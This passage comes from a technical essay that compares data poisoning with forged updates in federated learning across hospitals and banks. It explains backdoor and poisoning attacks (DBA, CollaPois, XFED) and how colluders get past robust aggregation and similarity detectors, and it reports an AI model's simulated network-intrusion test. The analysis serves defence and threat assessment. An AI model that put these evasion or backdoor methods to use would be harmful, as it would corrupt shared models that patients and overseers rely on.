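Deniability is less useful to a silo than to a social media user. Hospitals join a federation because they may not share their records, so an accused hospital usually cannot show its dataset to the other members. A hospital that forged its update can refuse on the same legal grounds as an honest one. Deniability therefore gives a data poisoner an advantage over a forger only if the members have agreed to admit an auditor.

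An auditor may also recognise the false records. In the experiment behind the equivalence theorem, the most efficient poison was images that looked nothing like digits. A hospital with such images among its chest scans could prove that it had trained correctly, but would struggle to explain where they came from. False records have to look ordinary to pass an inspection, which limits how much harm each one can do.

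### Access to records and access to software

An attacker can supply some bad records without special access, but falsifying most labels requires it. Shejwalkar and colleagues study a cross-silo attack in which a silo's own users, such as a bank's customers, contribute data with flipped labels. For a worst-case test, they assume that the silo trains on whatever its users contribute. A patient, however, can hardly flip a label that a radiologist assigns. They recognise part of this problem, writing that if silos remove mislabelled data, the attack to consider is clean-label poisoning, which they leave to later research.

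The argument that data poisoning is the most realistic attack compares a customer sending false information to a bank, which is easy, with a stranger taking over the bank's computers to forge updates, which is hard. It is fairer to compare what the same person could do by either method.

The management has almost equal access to the records and the training computers because it owns both. Kairouz and colleagues count such people as malicious clients, which they define as anyone with full administrative control of the device, whether that person broke in or had the control by design. An engineer who runs the training is in much the same position. An intruder has to break in for either attack, though an archive of scans may be easier to reach than the training computer because more people use it.

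The best reason to expect data poisoning more often than forged updates is that more people have the access it requires. Suppose 40 people at a hospital can edit labels and two others can change the training software. If each of the 42 is equally likely to take a bribe, there is about a 95% chance that the one who takes it can only edit labels. These numbers are invented, but most organisations probably do let many more people edit records than change software, which makes data poisoning the more likely attack by an employee. Forging updates may still be practical for the few who can change the software.

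Insiders with technical access are a documented threat. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the incidents that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. One group involved North Korean IT workers, who obtain jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Employers took a median of 122 days to find out. Someone hired to maintain computers may well be able to alter a training program, and may have no reason to touch a radiologist's labels.

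### Contracts and liability

Contracts and criminal law deter members only if the members expect to be caught. A member that weighs the matter coldly will cheat if

$$G > p\,L ,$$

where $G$ is what it gains, $L$ what it loses if the others prove the fraud, and $p$ the chance that they do. With 50 million euros at stake and a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss is only 500,000 euros. Real managers also care about patients, reputations and staying out of prison, so the formula overstates the temptation.

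Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that $p$ may be small, since a modest loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. They also mention that a company might be motivated to make its competitors' services slightly worse. These points weaken the claim that liability will keep members honest, although a severe penalty can deter people even when they are unlikely to face it.

Liability also applies to both attacks. A bank that knowingly enters false records breaks the same contract as one that forges an update. If the law deters data poisoning less, that is because a data poisoner is harder to convict, so the argument from liability depends on deniability. The law also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service, or a fraud ring that no police force has identified.

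A single member can forge its own update without partners or hacking, because it already owns the computer. This contradicts another of the argument's assumptions, that a dishonest scheme needs several members or one member that hacks others.

### How long intruders stay

Shejwalkar and colleagues cite three news stories about stolen passwords as evidence that breaches are short-lived. Such stories describe what the thieves took, but they are poor evidence of how long an intruder can stay in a company's systems or what an intruder can change there.

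Kutscher's figures give the claim some support. Across all of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. If a federation trains for three months, most such intruders would not last from the first round to the last. But the median in espionage cases was 122 days, and intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400.

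*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and Canada's cyber centre, describes one of these intrusions. The three agencies attribute it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. On 11 April 2024 the hackers entered an organisation through a web server. The next day they moved to an internal server, where they copied the database of user accounts and obtained the login of an outside firm that managed some of the organisation's systems. They used that login to reach the server that controls the organisation's virtual machines. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months after they first entered.

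The intruders also edited a start-up file so that the malware ran whenever the server booted, and the malware reinstalled itself if anything disrupted it. The malware let them create, delete and alter files. If a hospital trained its model on virtual machines under such a server, the intruders could probably have reached both its records and its training software.

Other cases lasted even longer. CISA (2024) and its partners reported that the group Volt Typhoon had kept footholds in some victims' systems for at least five years. According to Nextgov's *China is using advanced ‘Brickstorm’ malware against government and IT orgs* (2025), hackers had reportedly been inside F5, which supplies network equipment to businesses and government agencies, since 2023. F5 is the kind of professionally run organisation that the argument relies on, and in the case that CISA traced, the attackers got in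 partly by using the professional maintenance firm's login.

Even a bank that installs every patch immediately can be compromised before it has the patch. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a new flaw seven days before its patch appears, on average. Finance accounted for 14.6% of the targets in Mandiant's cases, second only to high technology. Ransomware groups are more common than spies, and besides stealing, they encrypt data, delete backups and create administrator accounts for themselves.

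None of these intruders is known to have tampered with a model during training. The cases show that some attackers can stay in a network long enough, and alter enough systems, to forge model updates, but not that they want to. The cases also disproportionately involve attacks on governments and technology companies by states with resources that few criminals have.

### Whether forging needs a long stay

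An intruder may need only brief access. After they alter the training program once, it will keep forging updates until the hospital reinstalls it. The program can also adapt without further instructions, because the same computer receives each new global model. Mouri and colleagues sketch similar malware for phones. It checks for signs that the phone takes part in federated learning, intercepts the training, and computes each false update from the phone's own data and the global models it has received. Their scenario is hypothetical, but it does not require the device to be a phone.

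Data poisoning also suits an attacker who has only brief access, because false labels remain after the intrusion ends. The hospital is less likely to undo them by accident than changes to the training program. Organisations update their software often, and an update may overwrite the intruder's changes, but they seldom relabel old scans.

### What an intrusion costs

Breaking in also appears to be getting easier. Criminal groups that specialize in breaking in now hand over the access to other groups that exploit it. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An attacker who wanted to poison a hospital's model could perhaps get access from a group that had already broken in.

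Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how well AI models can attack a company network. It built a simulated network and set a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a later version did better. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that the testers had told the model to attack, given it access to the network, and used vulnerable networks.

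Bowley calculated on a personal blog, using the institute's own figures, that a human expert would still have done the job more cheaply and reliably (*AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*). That may not remain true for long. But if a human expert can take over a poorly defended network in 20 hours, a small clinic with one IT technician is already within reach of many attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues had large corporations in mind, whereas a federation of hospitals may include clinics like this one.

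### Attestation and trusted hardware

A federation can make forging much harder by checking what each member's computer is running. The evidence for this, called attestation, relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change.

1. The hospital loads the approved training program into the protected area.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters a single instruction. It signs the fingerprint, together with a random number that the server has just sent, using a key built into the chip.
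3. The server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The random number stops the hospital from replaying an old answer.
4. The server sends the global model in encrypted form, so that only the protected program can read it.
5. The program trains on the hospital's records and signs the update. The server rejects any update without a valid signature.

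An honest update is $\Delta_k = T(w_t, D_k)$, and attestation fixes the training procedure $T$ and the global model $w_t$. The protected program can also count the records and draw its own random numbers, so the hospital cannot exaggerate the size of its dataset or tamper with the order of the scans. But the hospital still chooses the records $D_k$. If the attestation hardware worked perfectly, data poisoning would be the main attack left to a member, even if members did not fear the law.

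It could also keep the data poisoner from seeing the global model. If the model never leaves the protected area during training, the management can't inspect it for weaknesses, and the blind attacker of Shejwalkar and colleagues becomes realistic even for a silo. Members may resist this because they want to test the model on their own patients before training ends. The server could also collect a fingerprint of each hospital's dataset before the first round, and the program could reject any other data. An attacker would then have to plan the poisoning in advance, but honest hospitals could not add new patients or correct old mistakes without asking the others.

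Kairouz and colleagues suggest extending attestation to the source of the data, so that a phone might prove it had computed its update from pictures taken by its own camera. A hospital's scanner could sign its images in the same way, which would rule out invented scans. Signing would not protect the labels, because a person decides what a scan shows. Farhadkhani and colleagues want learning systems to use only data signed by a known source, but add that "even signed data cannot be wholeheartedly trusted", since the person who signs may want to mislead.

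Attestation also makes it easier for a data poisoner to appear honest. Each update comes with proof that the hospital trained correctly, so the hospital no longer has to open its archive to an auditor to show this. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Kairouz and colleagues list as another way to verify a computation, would have the same effect because they show that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it.

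The hardware is not yet as dependable as assumed above. Kairouz and colleagues called it an open challenge to build a trusted execution environment that nobody can exploit. Small devices also have limited memory for protected computation. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) describes a system for such devices that protects only some of a network's layers at a time. That can be enough to keep data private, as intended, but an attacker who controls the other layers could still forge their part of the update. *Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that trusted hardware can protect training on the client as well as averaging on the server, but that its availability and scalability remain limited in large deployments. A federation of ten hospitals could obtain the hardware more easily than one of ten million phone owners.

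Current practice relies more on procedure. In the OpenFold3 project, each company vetted the training software before using it. This protects a company from a harmful program, but doesn't prove to the other four that the company kept running the program it vetted. According to the same survey, some frameworks keep a permanent record on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite. Such a log can show who sent which update and when, but not that the update came from honest training, let alone from true records.

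### Documented attacks

No one has publicly documented an attack on a working cross-silo federation, whether by poisoned data or by forged updates. Mouri and colleagues' scenario concerns Google's phone keyboard, and they call it hypothetical. The intrusions that CISA and Mandiant describe happened to real organisations but did not involve federated training.

Real cases of data poisoning come from services that take data from the public, such as the spam filter and the chatbot in NIST's taxonomy. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite fake reviews and the roughly six billion fake accounts that Facebook reported removing in 2019. These cases show that people poison data when they can do so from home, without risk, and for some gain. Banks that retrain on new payments face similar attackers. At hospitals that train on old scans, only staff, suppliers or intruders could poison the data.

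The lack of known attacks on silos is only weak evidence that they are safe. Few federations are in regular use, and most are young. A member that discovered an attack would have little reason to publicise it, and an untargeted attack might be mistaken for ordinary poor performance. The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone looks. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, which leaves them unable to tell how an intruder who stayed for 400 days got in. A hospital that finds 20 wrong labels a year after training may be unable to tell who changed them or whether they did so deliberately.

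## How colluding clients coordinate, and whether they would

Compromised clients collude when they share information or plan their contributions jointly. Three compromised hospitals in a federation of ten have almost a third of the weight, and they can use it better if they collude. Kairouz and colleagues list collusion among their axes of attacker capability, and write that it can make forged updates more effective and harder to detect.

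Collusion can be classified by timing. In within-update collusion, clients in the same round coordinate their attack on that round. In cross-update collusion, clients from past rounds coordinate with clients in later ones.

Cross-update collusion helps an attacker who controls phones, because the server may contact each phone only once. A phone that took part in round 10 can pass on what it learned to a phone that the server picks in round 400. Silos gain less from it because each one takes part in every round and receives every global model.

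Colluding clients can still benefit from taking turns. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes "on-off" attacks, in which malicious clients alternate between good and bad behaviour to build a reputation or escape detectors that check a client's history. If three hospitals take turns, with one poisoning each round, every round contains a poisoned update, but two thirds of each hospital's updates are honest. Hospitals that control only their records would have to insert the false labels before each turn and remove them afterwards, leaving traces in the archive's log.

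### What colluders gain

Colluders can pool what they know about honest updates. A single hospital can train on its genuine records to see what one honest update looks like, but it can't tell how much honest updates vary. Three colluding hospitals can estimate that variation by comparing their honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that compromised clients exchange both data and updates for this purpose.

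Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg used such estimates in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the attack described earlier that slightly shifts the average honest update. All the colluders send the same update, with each parameter $z$ standard deviations from its average, where $z$ depends on how many clients are honest and how many are compromised. Suppose three colluding hospitals would change one parameter by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 if they trained on their genuine records. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so with $z = -1$ all three send 0.8, which one of them would have sent honestly.

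Colluders can also push the model in the same direction. If three hospitals each add an error of length 1 in an agreed direction, the combined error has length 3. If each picks a random direction in a model with millions of parameters, the three directions will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular, and the combined error will have length about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7. With $m$ attackers, agreeing on a direction multiplies the combined error by about $\sqrt{m}$ compared with picking directions at random, without making any single update longer.

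Finally, colluders can divide the poison so that each share looks mild. To lower the average of ten values by 0.3, attackers must lower their total by 3. One hospital acting alone would have to lower its value by 3, but three hospitals would each have to lower theirs by only 1.

Colluding clients can also divide a backdoor among themselves, as Xie, Huang, Chen and Li proposed in *DBA* (2020), short for "distributed backdoor attacks". Each client trains on part of the trigger, which makes its updates less conspicuous. For example, four hospitals might each add a small mark to a different corner of some of their scans. The attacker later activates the backdoor with a scan that has all four marks, although no hospital trained on such a scan.

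### An example with ten hospitals

Suppose seven honest hospitals change a parameter by 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The average of these changes is 1.0. The other three hospitals are compromised, and the table shows the result for three choices of what they send. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest values.

| The three compromised hospitals send | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
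|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When all three send 0, the trimmed mean is hardly better than the plain average. The server drops one zero and the honest 1.3 but keeps the other two zeros. If the server allowed for three bad hospitals instead of one, it would drop all three zeros, but also the honest values 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The average of the remaining four is 0.85, so the colluders still lower the result even though the server discards everything they sent.

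The median is 0.85 whether the colluders send 0 or 0.8, because it depends only on the order of the values near the middle. They gain nothing by exaggerating, so they may as well send 0.8 and look honest.

Colluders can even do more damage by sending less extreme values. Suppose the server uses Krum and allows for three bad hospitals. If the colluders all send zero, Krum still picks 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. But if they all send 0.8, they form a tight group of four with the honest hospital that also sent 0.8. Krum favours updates with close neighbours, so it picks 0.8, which is further from the honest average than the 0.94 that plain averaging would give.

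Values of 0, 1 and 2 do no harm because they cancel out. However, three hospitals that all wanted to lower the parameter might each send 0 without communicating. The damage in the example comes from their shared aim, whether or not they discussed it.

### When colluders control only data

Colluders who can change only their records cannot make the approved software return exactly 0, or any other number they have agreed on. This restriction reduces some advantages of collusion more than others.

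Pooling knowledge still helps colluding clients choose poison that will not stand out. The law may forbid hospitals to exchange scans, but their managers could exchange model updates, and an intruder with access to several hospitals' systems could copy the scans.

Agreeing on a direction is less useful. Three hospitals can easily decide to relabel the same kind of tumour as healthy tissue, but each hospital's update also depends on the rest of its records. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured the angles between updates from clients that trained on poisoned data. The more the clients' data differed, the wider these angles became, and the poisoned updates were about as scattered as honest ones.

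Coordination also adds little to the simplest attack, label flipping. In the logistic regression example, if three of the ten hospitals flip all their tumour labels, the model's certainty falls from nearly 100% to 70%, because it settles at one minus the share of flipped labels. The result is the same if the hospitals never communicate, since every flipped label pushes the model in the same direction.

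Colluders can divide poisoned records among themselves nearly as effectively as forged updates. In the earlier example, a single poisoner needed 226 mislabelled scans of a rare tumour, or 23% of its records, to outnumber the correct ones at nine honest hospitals. With three colluders, the seven honest hospitals have only 175 correct scans, so each colluder needs 59 mislabelled ones, or about 6% of its records. An auditor who checks a random sample at one hospital is much more likely to mistake an error rate of 6% for ordinary carelessness than one of 23%. Colluders can divide a trigger in the same way, since each needs to alter only some of its images.

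### CollaPois

Lai and colleagues' CollaPois attack shows how much colluders can gain by agreeing on a target. It is a model-poisoning attack, although it starts with poisoned data.

1. The attacker gathers the records of all the compromised clients in one place.
2. It copies some of the images, warps them so slightly that people do not notice, and gives the copies a false label of its choice. For text, it uses a fixed term instead of the warp.
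3. It trains its own model $X$ on the genuine and altered records together. This model works well on ordinary inputs but gives the chosen answer whenever the trigger is present.
4. It sends $X$ once to every compromised client.
5. In each round, a compromised client ignores its own records and sends $\Delta = \psi\,(X - w_t)$, where $\psi$ is a random number between 0.9 and 1.

The fake-client attack by Cao and Gong uses the same kind of formula, but its target is a useless model, whereas the target here is a useful one. The global model can therefore move towards $X$ without becoming noticeably worse at its normal task. The random factor $\psi$ keeps the server from calculating $X$ exactly.

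Lai and colleagues tested the attack on tweets held by 5,600 simulated clients and handwritten characters held by 3,400. With 1% of the clients compromised and no defence, the backdoor worked on an average of 91% of the triggered character images. On the tweets, its success rate was about 26% higher than that of the best rival attack, ordinary data poisoning. With only 0.5% compromised, and despite robust training methods, the backdoor succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients. Success rates differ between clients because some adapt the model to their own data and each has different test data. The attack was most successful on clients whose mix of labels resembled that of the attacker's pooled data.

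These federations were much larger than a cross-silo one. The server picked each client with a probability of 1% in each round, so with 56 compromised clients among 5,600, two or more would have taken part in the same round only about 11% of the time. Most of the collusion was therefore across rounds, with different clients pulling towards the same $X$ at different times. In a cross-silo federation, three colluding hospitals would all do this in every round.

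Lai and colleagues argue that the attack needs fewer colluders when the honest clients' data differ more. Honest updates then point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the colluders' updates all point towards $X$. They derive a minimum number of colluders for a difficult case, in which every honest update pulls away from $X$ at an angle $\beta$ from the directly opposite direction. If all updates have length 1 before the colluders multiply theirs by an average of 0.95, then $c$ colluders among ten hospitals need

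$$0.95\,c \;\ge\; (10 - c)\cos\beta .$$

At an angle of 60° this takes four colluders, and at 80° it takes two. Lai and colleagues' formula gives four and one, because it replaces $\cos\beta$ with the approximation $1 - \beta^2/2$, which is too small at wide angles. Their reasoning holds, but the formula understates the number of colluders needed when the honest clients differ most.

Differences between the clients' data also had a modest measured effect. The average success rate was 83% when the data differed most and 80% when they were nearly alike. CollaPois is good evidence that a few clients that forge their updates are more dangerous when they share a target. This evidence applies only weakly to colluding hospitals that must run the approved software, because they cannot send $X - w_t$.

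### Whether attackers need to communicate

Mouri and colleagues think that collusion is "not a realistic threat" among silos, and designed the XFED attack to work without it. They define an attack as non-collusive if no compromised client shares information with another, or with a central controller, while preparing its update. Anything the client already has, such as the attacker's program, does not count. If two hospital directors agreed beforehand to corrupt the model and never discussed it again, their attack would arguably count as non-collusive, although they colluded in the ordinary sense. An attacker could also include CollaPois's target model in malware, so that the infected clients would not need to communicate during training.

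In XFED, each compromised client first trains honestly, and then moves the result in a harmful direction by a carefully chosen distance. If $\phi$ is the client's trained model, it sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert} .$$

Mouri and colleagues call $\phi$ an update, but they define it as the whole local model, not just the change. The formula therefore shrinks every parameter towards zero. All clients start the round from the same global model, so their trained models are similar and shrink in nearly the same direction, without anyone having to announce zero as the common target.

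The client sets the distance $\mu$ from how much the global model has changed in past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median deviation from it. If a parameter has changed by 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12, the median is 0.09, the median deviation is 0.01, and the result is 0.13. $\mu$ is the length of the vector of these results over all parameters. The client uses this distance because the server has accepted changes of this size before and will probably accept them again.

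Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets, usually with 20% of the clients compromised. One test used the CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 clients, a plausible number for a cross-silo federation. Without an attack, the model was 80% to 87% accurate, depending on the aggregation rule. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost under attack. Fang and colleagues' 2020 attack lets the compromised clients share their updates and tailors the poison to the server's aggregation rule. The fake-client attack is by Xie, Fang and Gong.

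| Aggregation rule | XFED | A Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues | Fake clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.5 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| Median | 26.1 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.2 | 38.6 | 52.4 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.9 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 3.5 |

In this test, at least one rival attack did more damage than XFED under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, although Mouri and colleagues write that XFED beats all earlier attacks by a substantial margin in almost all cases. XFED did the most damage against five newer defences on the same photographs. Ten attackers that never communicated were roughly as harmful as ten that did.

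The attacks in the table differ in design as well as in whether the attackers communicate, so the results don't show that communication is worthless. A direct test would run the same attack twice, once with pooled information and once without. The clients in the table's experiment also had data from the same distribution, so each attacker could closely estimate the other clients' models from its own honestly trained one. Colluding hospitals with different patient populations would learn more from pooling information.

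XFED also requires control of the update. Mouri and colleagues note that attackers in several earlier studies of data poisoning did not communicate, but that their attacks often did little damage, especially against robust aggregation rules.

Their argument that collusion is impractical fits phones much better than silos. In a system with a million phones, they say, an attacker would need to control about 200,000 of them, keep them synchronised as they join and leave, and run a central controller that could fail or trigger a firewall alert. In a system with ten hospitals, the same share is two hospitals, whose directors can coordinate by telephone. Mouri and colleagues add that coordination between silos would be easy to detect, but they don't explain how. The server has access only to what each hospital sends it, and hospitals exchange messages every day for legitimate reasons.

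They also somewhat misstate the argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues, whom they report as saying that collusive attacks are impractical because coordination is costly and risks detection. The costs Shejwalkar and colleagues describe are those of breaking into phones, hiding from anti-malware software and keeping the malicious code up to date. They assume that clients an attacker already controls can exchange data and updates freely. They also argue that colluding silos would risk a breach of contract, which is a reason to doubt that companies would conspire but does not apply to one person who already controls several silos.

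### Conspiracy among members

Independent organisations have several reasons not to conspire, including the risk of exposure. Each extra member strengthens the attack but could also reveal it. If each of three partners independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, through a careless email or a confession, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%.

Colluding clients must also want the model to make the same errors. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes silos as organisations with potentially conflicting objectives, which may be tempted mainly to learn about their competitors' data. A bank that wants the shared model to misjudge restaurants needs partners that also lend to restaurants, and those banks are its most direct competitors.

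*Power to the Clients* studies selfish members, called "dictator clients", that make such alliances fragile. A dictator client tries to keep its own influence on the global model and erase everyone else's, without necessarily lowering overall accuracy. Dictators may cooperate, come into conflict or deceive one another. For example, two hospitals might agree to erase the influence of the other eight, but each would do better still if it also erased its partner's.

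Shared commercial interests can outweigh these difficulties. Companies form cartels to fix prices despite the penalties and the risk that a partner will confess. Three banks that lend heavily to restaurants could all profit if the other seven began to turn restaurants away. They could also keep the plan simple, since agreeing once on which labels to change is enough for an attack that lasts throughout training.

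Designers of defences often allow for collusion whether or not they think it likely. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that malicious silos may coordinate what they send. The 2025 paper on homomorphic encryption assumes that colluders are too few to win a majority vote. *PPFPL* (2025), which describes a defence against data poisoning, assumes that fewer than half of the silos are malicious, which would still allow four in a federation of ten. It justifies this limit by the high reputation of large organisations. These are cautious assumptions for testing a defence, and none of the papers offers them as evidence that silos have colluded.

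### One owner, intruder or supplier

The same person or attacker can also influence several silos without any agreement between them. This seems more likely than a conspiracy, because it takes only one dishonest person or one successful intrusion.

Common ownership is the simplest case. If one company owns four of the ten hospitals, its management can order all four to change their labels. No independent partner has to risk a breach of contract, and the four hospitals may already share staff and computers. Krum can tolerate at most three malicious clients among ten. The other members can reduce the danger by asking who owns each hospital before training starts, and by giving all of one owner's hospitals the combined weight of a single member. That would be unfair to an honest owner with four large datasets, so the members may prefer an audit.

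An intruder can enter several silos through a firm that serves all of them. In the BRICKSTORM case described earlier, the hackers used the login of an outside firm that managed some of the victim's systems. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 2% chance of being under an intruder's control during training. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that four or more hospitals are affected is about 0.003%. But if four of them use the same maintenance firm, and an intruder has a 2% chance of getting into all four through it, the chance is at least 2%, more than 600 times as high. These percentages are invented, but they show why assessing each hospital's security separately can be badly misleading.

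The intruder would also have all the advantages of collusion. It could pool the four hospitals' records, choose one target for all of them and divide the poisoned data among them as it liked. It would not need to persuade anyone, and the hospitals would not know.

A dishonest labelling contractor, like the one described earlier, also coordinates the clients it compromises. If it tells its staff to mark one kind of small tumour as healthy tissue at all four hospitals it serves, the hospitals push the model in a similar direction without communicating about it. Mouri and colleagues describe the same effect with malware, which an attacker could spread through a tampered software update. Every infected client would then carry out the same programmed attack.

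The common source may also be public data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on models with hidden backdoors, cites research showing that attackers can influence a model without access to it by altering parts of the data that organisations collect from the web. That research is about general-purpose models rather than federations, but hospitals also use public data. If each of ten hospitals adds the same 500 public scans to 1,000 of its own, and someone has tampered with 50 of the public scans, then 3.3% of the records at every hospital are bad and, as with a contractor that serves every member, no honest majority remains.

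A supplier has less control over an attack than colluding hospitals would. It usually can't see the global model or adjust the poison between rounds, and each hospital dilutes the poison with its own records. But an attack that targets one rare tumour doesn't need much adjustment.

### Detecting colluders by similarity

Colluders that push in the same direction send similar updates, which gives the server a way to look for them. It can compare two updates by the cosine of the angle between them:

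$$\cos(\Delta_j, \Delta_k) = \frac{\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert} .$$

The cosine of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a model with two parameters, honest updates of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6. Colluding updates of (−2, 1) and (−4, 2) have a cosine of 1, although one is twice as long as the other, so changing an update's length does not hide the resemblance.

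FoolsGold, a defence that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, treats clients with unusually similar updates as attackers. It relies on honest clients having different data, so that their updates differ more than those of attackers with a common goal.

That assumption can easily fail among silos. Two honest hospitals in the same city may treat similar patients, use the same model of scanner and follow the same guidelines. Their updates might be (3, 1) and (3.1, 0.9), with a cosine similarity of 0.999, and FoolsGold would flag both. Large datasets make the problem worse because they average out the chance differences between the hospitals' updates. Lai and colleagues found that the angles between honest updates narrow as the clients' data become more alike.

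Mouri and colleagues found FoolsGold unreliable. With FoolsGold defending against XFED, the model lost 4.7 percentage points of accuracy with 40 clients training on pictures of clothing, but 53.6 points with 50 clients training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On handwritten digits, the defence did badly when few clients were malicious, better as their number grew, and worse again when there were many. The clients in these tests had similar data, which makes honest updates hardest to tell from colluding ones.

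Colluders who forge their updates can also disguise the similarity between them. Suppose both want to send (−2, 1). They agree on a perpendicular vector of the same length, such as (1, 2). One adds it and the other subtracts it, so they send (−1, 3) and (−3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. The sum is still (−4, 2), so the effect on the plain average is unchanged. Each update is about 1.4 times as long as the original, which might attract attention. The trick depends on coordination, since two copies of malware acting alone would need some way to choose opposite signs.

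CollaPois disguises malicious updates less exactly. The attacker chooses the range of the random factor $\psi$ so that the angles between colluding updates and a set of reference updates resemble the angles for honest clients' updates. Lai and colleagues report that standard statistical tests found no significant difference, and that a common rule for spotting outliers would have rejected a malicious update only 3.5% of the time.

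Colluders who control only data cannot add and subtract a chosen vector, but each could mislabel a different group of scans to make their updates less alike. This may be unnecessary, because if each hospital adds a few false labels to a large and different set of genuine records, their updates will resemble each other mainly in the parts of the model that respond to the mislabeled scans. A comparison of whole updates could easily miss that resemblance.

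The server cannot make these comparisons if the federation uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the combined update. Even without it, high similarity between two hospitals' updates shows only that the hospitals have something in common, which may be their patients, a supplier or an intruder. The members can narrow down the cause by listing their owners, labelling contractors, sources of public data and maintenance firms before training begins. If two hospitals with similar updates share a labelling contractor, an auditor can have someone else relabel a sample of the scans that the contractor handled at both.

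## How much damage data poisoning does in experiments

Whether false labels change a model's predictions depends mostly on how many correct labels they compete with. In the logistic example given earlier, with tumour scans that all look alike, the predicted probability of a tumour settles at one minus the share of false labels. If $h$ scans carry the correct label and $f$ the false label "no tumour", this is

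$$p = \frac{h}{h + f}.$$

If each of ten hospitals has 100 scans of a common tumour and one hospital flips all its labels, the fraction of these scans still labelled as tumours, $p$, is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A model that reports a tumour whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5 still gives the right answer for every patient with this tumour.

A rare tumour is much easier to attack. Suppose the nine honest hospitals have only five scans of it between them, and the tenth contributes 50 more, all labelled "no tumour". Then $p$ is 5/55, or about 0.09, and the model misses the tumour every time. The attacker needs only half as many false labels as in the failed attack on the common tumour. If each hospital has 1,000 scans in total, the 50 mislabelled scans are 5% of one hospital's records and 0.5% of the federation's.

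Overall accuracy would hardly change. If the rare tumour is as uncommon among new patients as in the honest data, it affects five in 9,000, and missing every case would lower accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. The attack would therefore look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

Poisoning does less damage in real training than in this calculation. Rare tumours usually resemble common ones, so correct labels on the common ones push the prediction for the rare ones back up. The model may also need many rounds to converge, because only 55 of the 10,000 records bear directly on the rare tumour.

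### Fifty silos with dishonest users

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in a simulated federation of 50 silos, all of which took part in every round. The server took a plain average of the silos' updates. The false labels came from the silos' own users, such as a bank's customers. Each silo had the same number of users. The attacker controlled a percentage of these users, and each user it controlled supplied 100 times as much data as an average user.

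The attacker chose the false labels in one of two ways. One was to reverse the class numbers, so that with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. The other was to train a substitute model and give each record the label that this model rated least likely. The study used three public datasets: handwritten characters in 62 classes, the CIFAR-10 photographs, and shopping records in 100 classes.

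The compromised users were either spread across the silos or concentrated in a few. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 50 compromised users and silos that hold 50 users each. Spreading the compromised users out would put one in every silo, while concentrating them would fill a single silo.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy, plotted in an appendix, as negligible whether the bad users are concentrated in a few silos or spread across silos. They conclude that data poisoning has "no impact" on silos even under plain averaging. They explain that honest silos far outnumber the bad ones in the concentrated case, and that honest users far outnumber the bad ones within each silo when the bad users are spread out.

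The second half of that explanation counts people, but a silo trains on records. If a fraction $M$ of the users is compromised and each brings 100 times the usual amount of data, the share of records that are false is

$$\frac{100M}{100M + (1 - M)} .$$

The share of false labels is 9% when 0.1% of users are compromised, 50% when 1% are, and 67% when 2% are, as in the illustration. The logistic model still answers correctly with 9% false labels, but with 67% it would learn the false labels instead of the true ones. The finding is therefore easy to believe for 0.1% of users, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, but hard to believe for 2% unless the silos limit how much data each user may contribute. The study recommends such a limit for phones and found it highly effective.

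The result in the concentrated case depends on how the server weights the silos. The compromised silo in the illustration would have a weight of 2% if all 50 silos counted equally, but 67% if they were weighted by number of records. Equal weights seem more likely, because Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a server with no access to the size of each client's dataset.

### From 50 silos to ten

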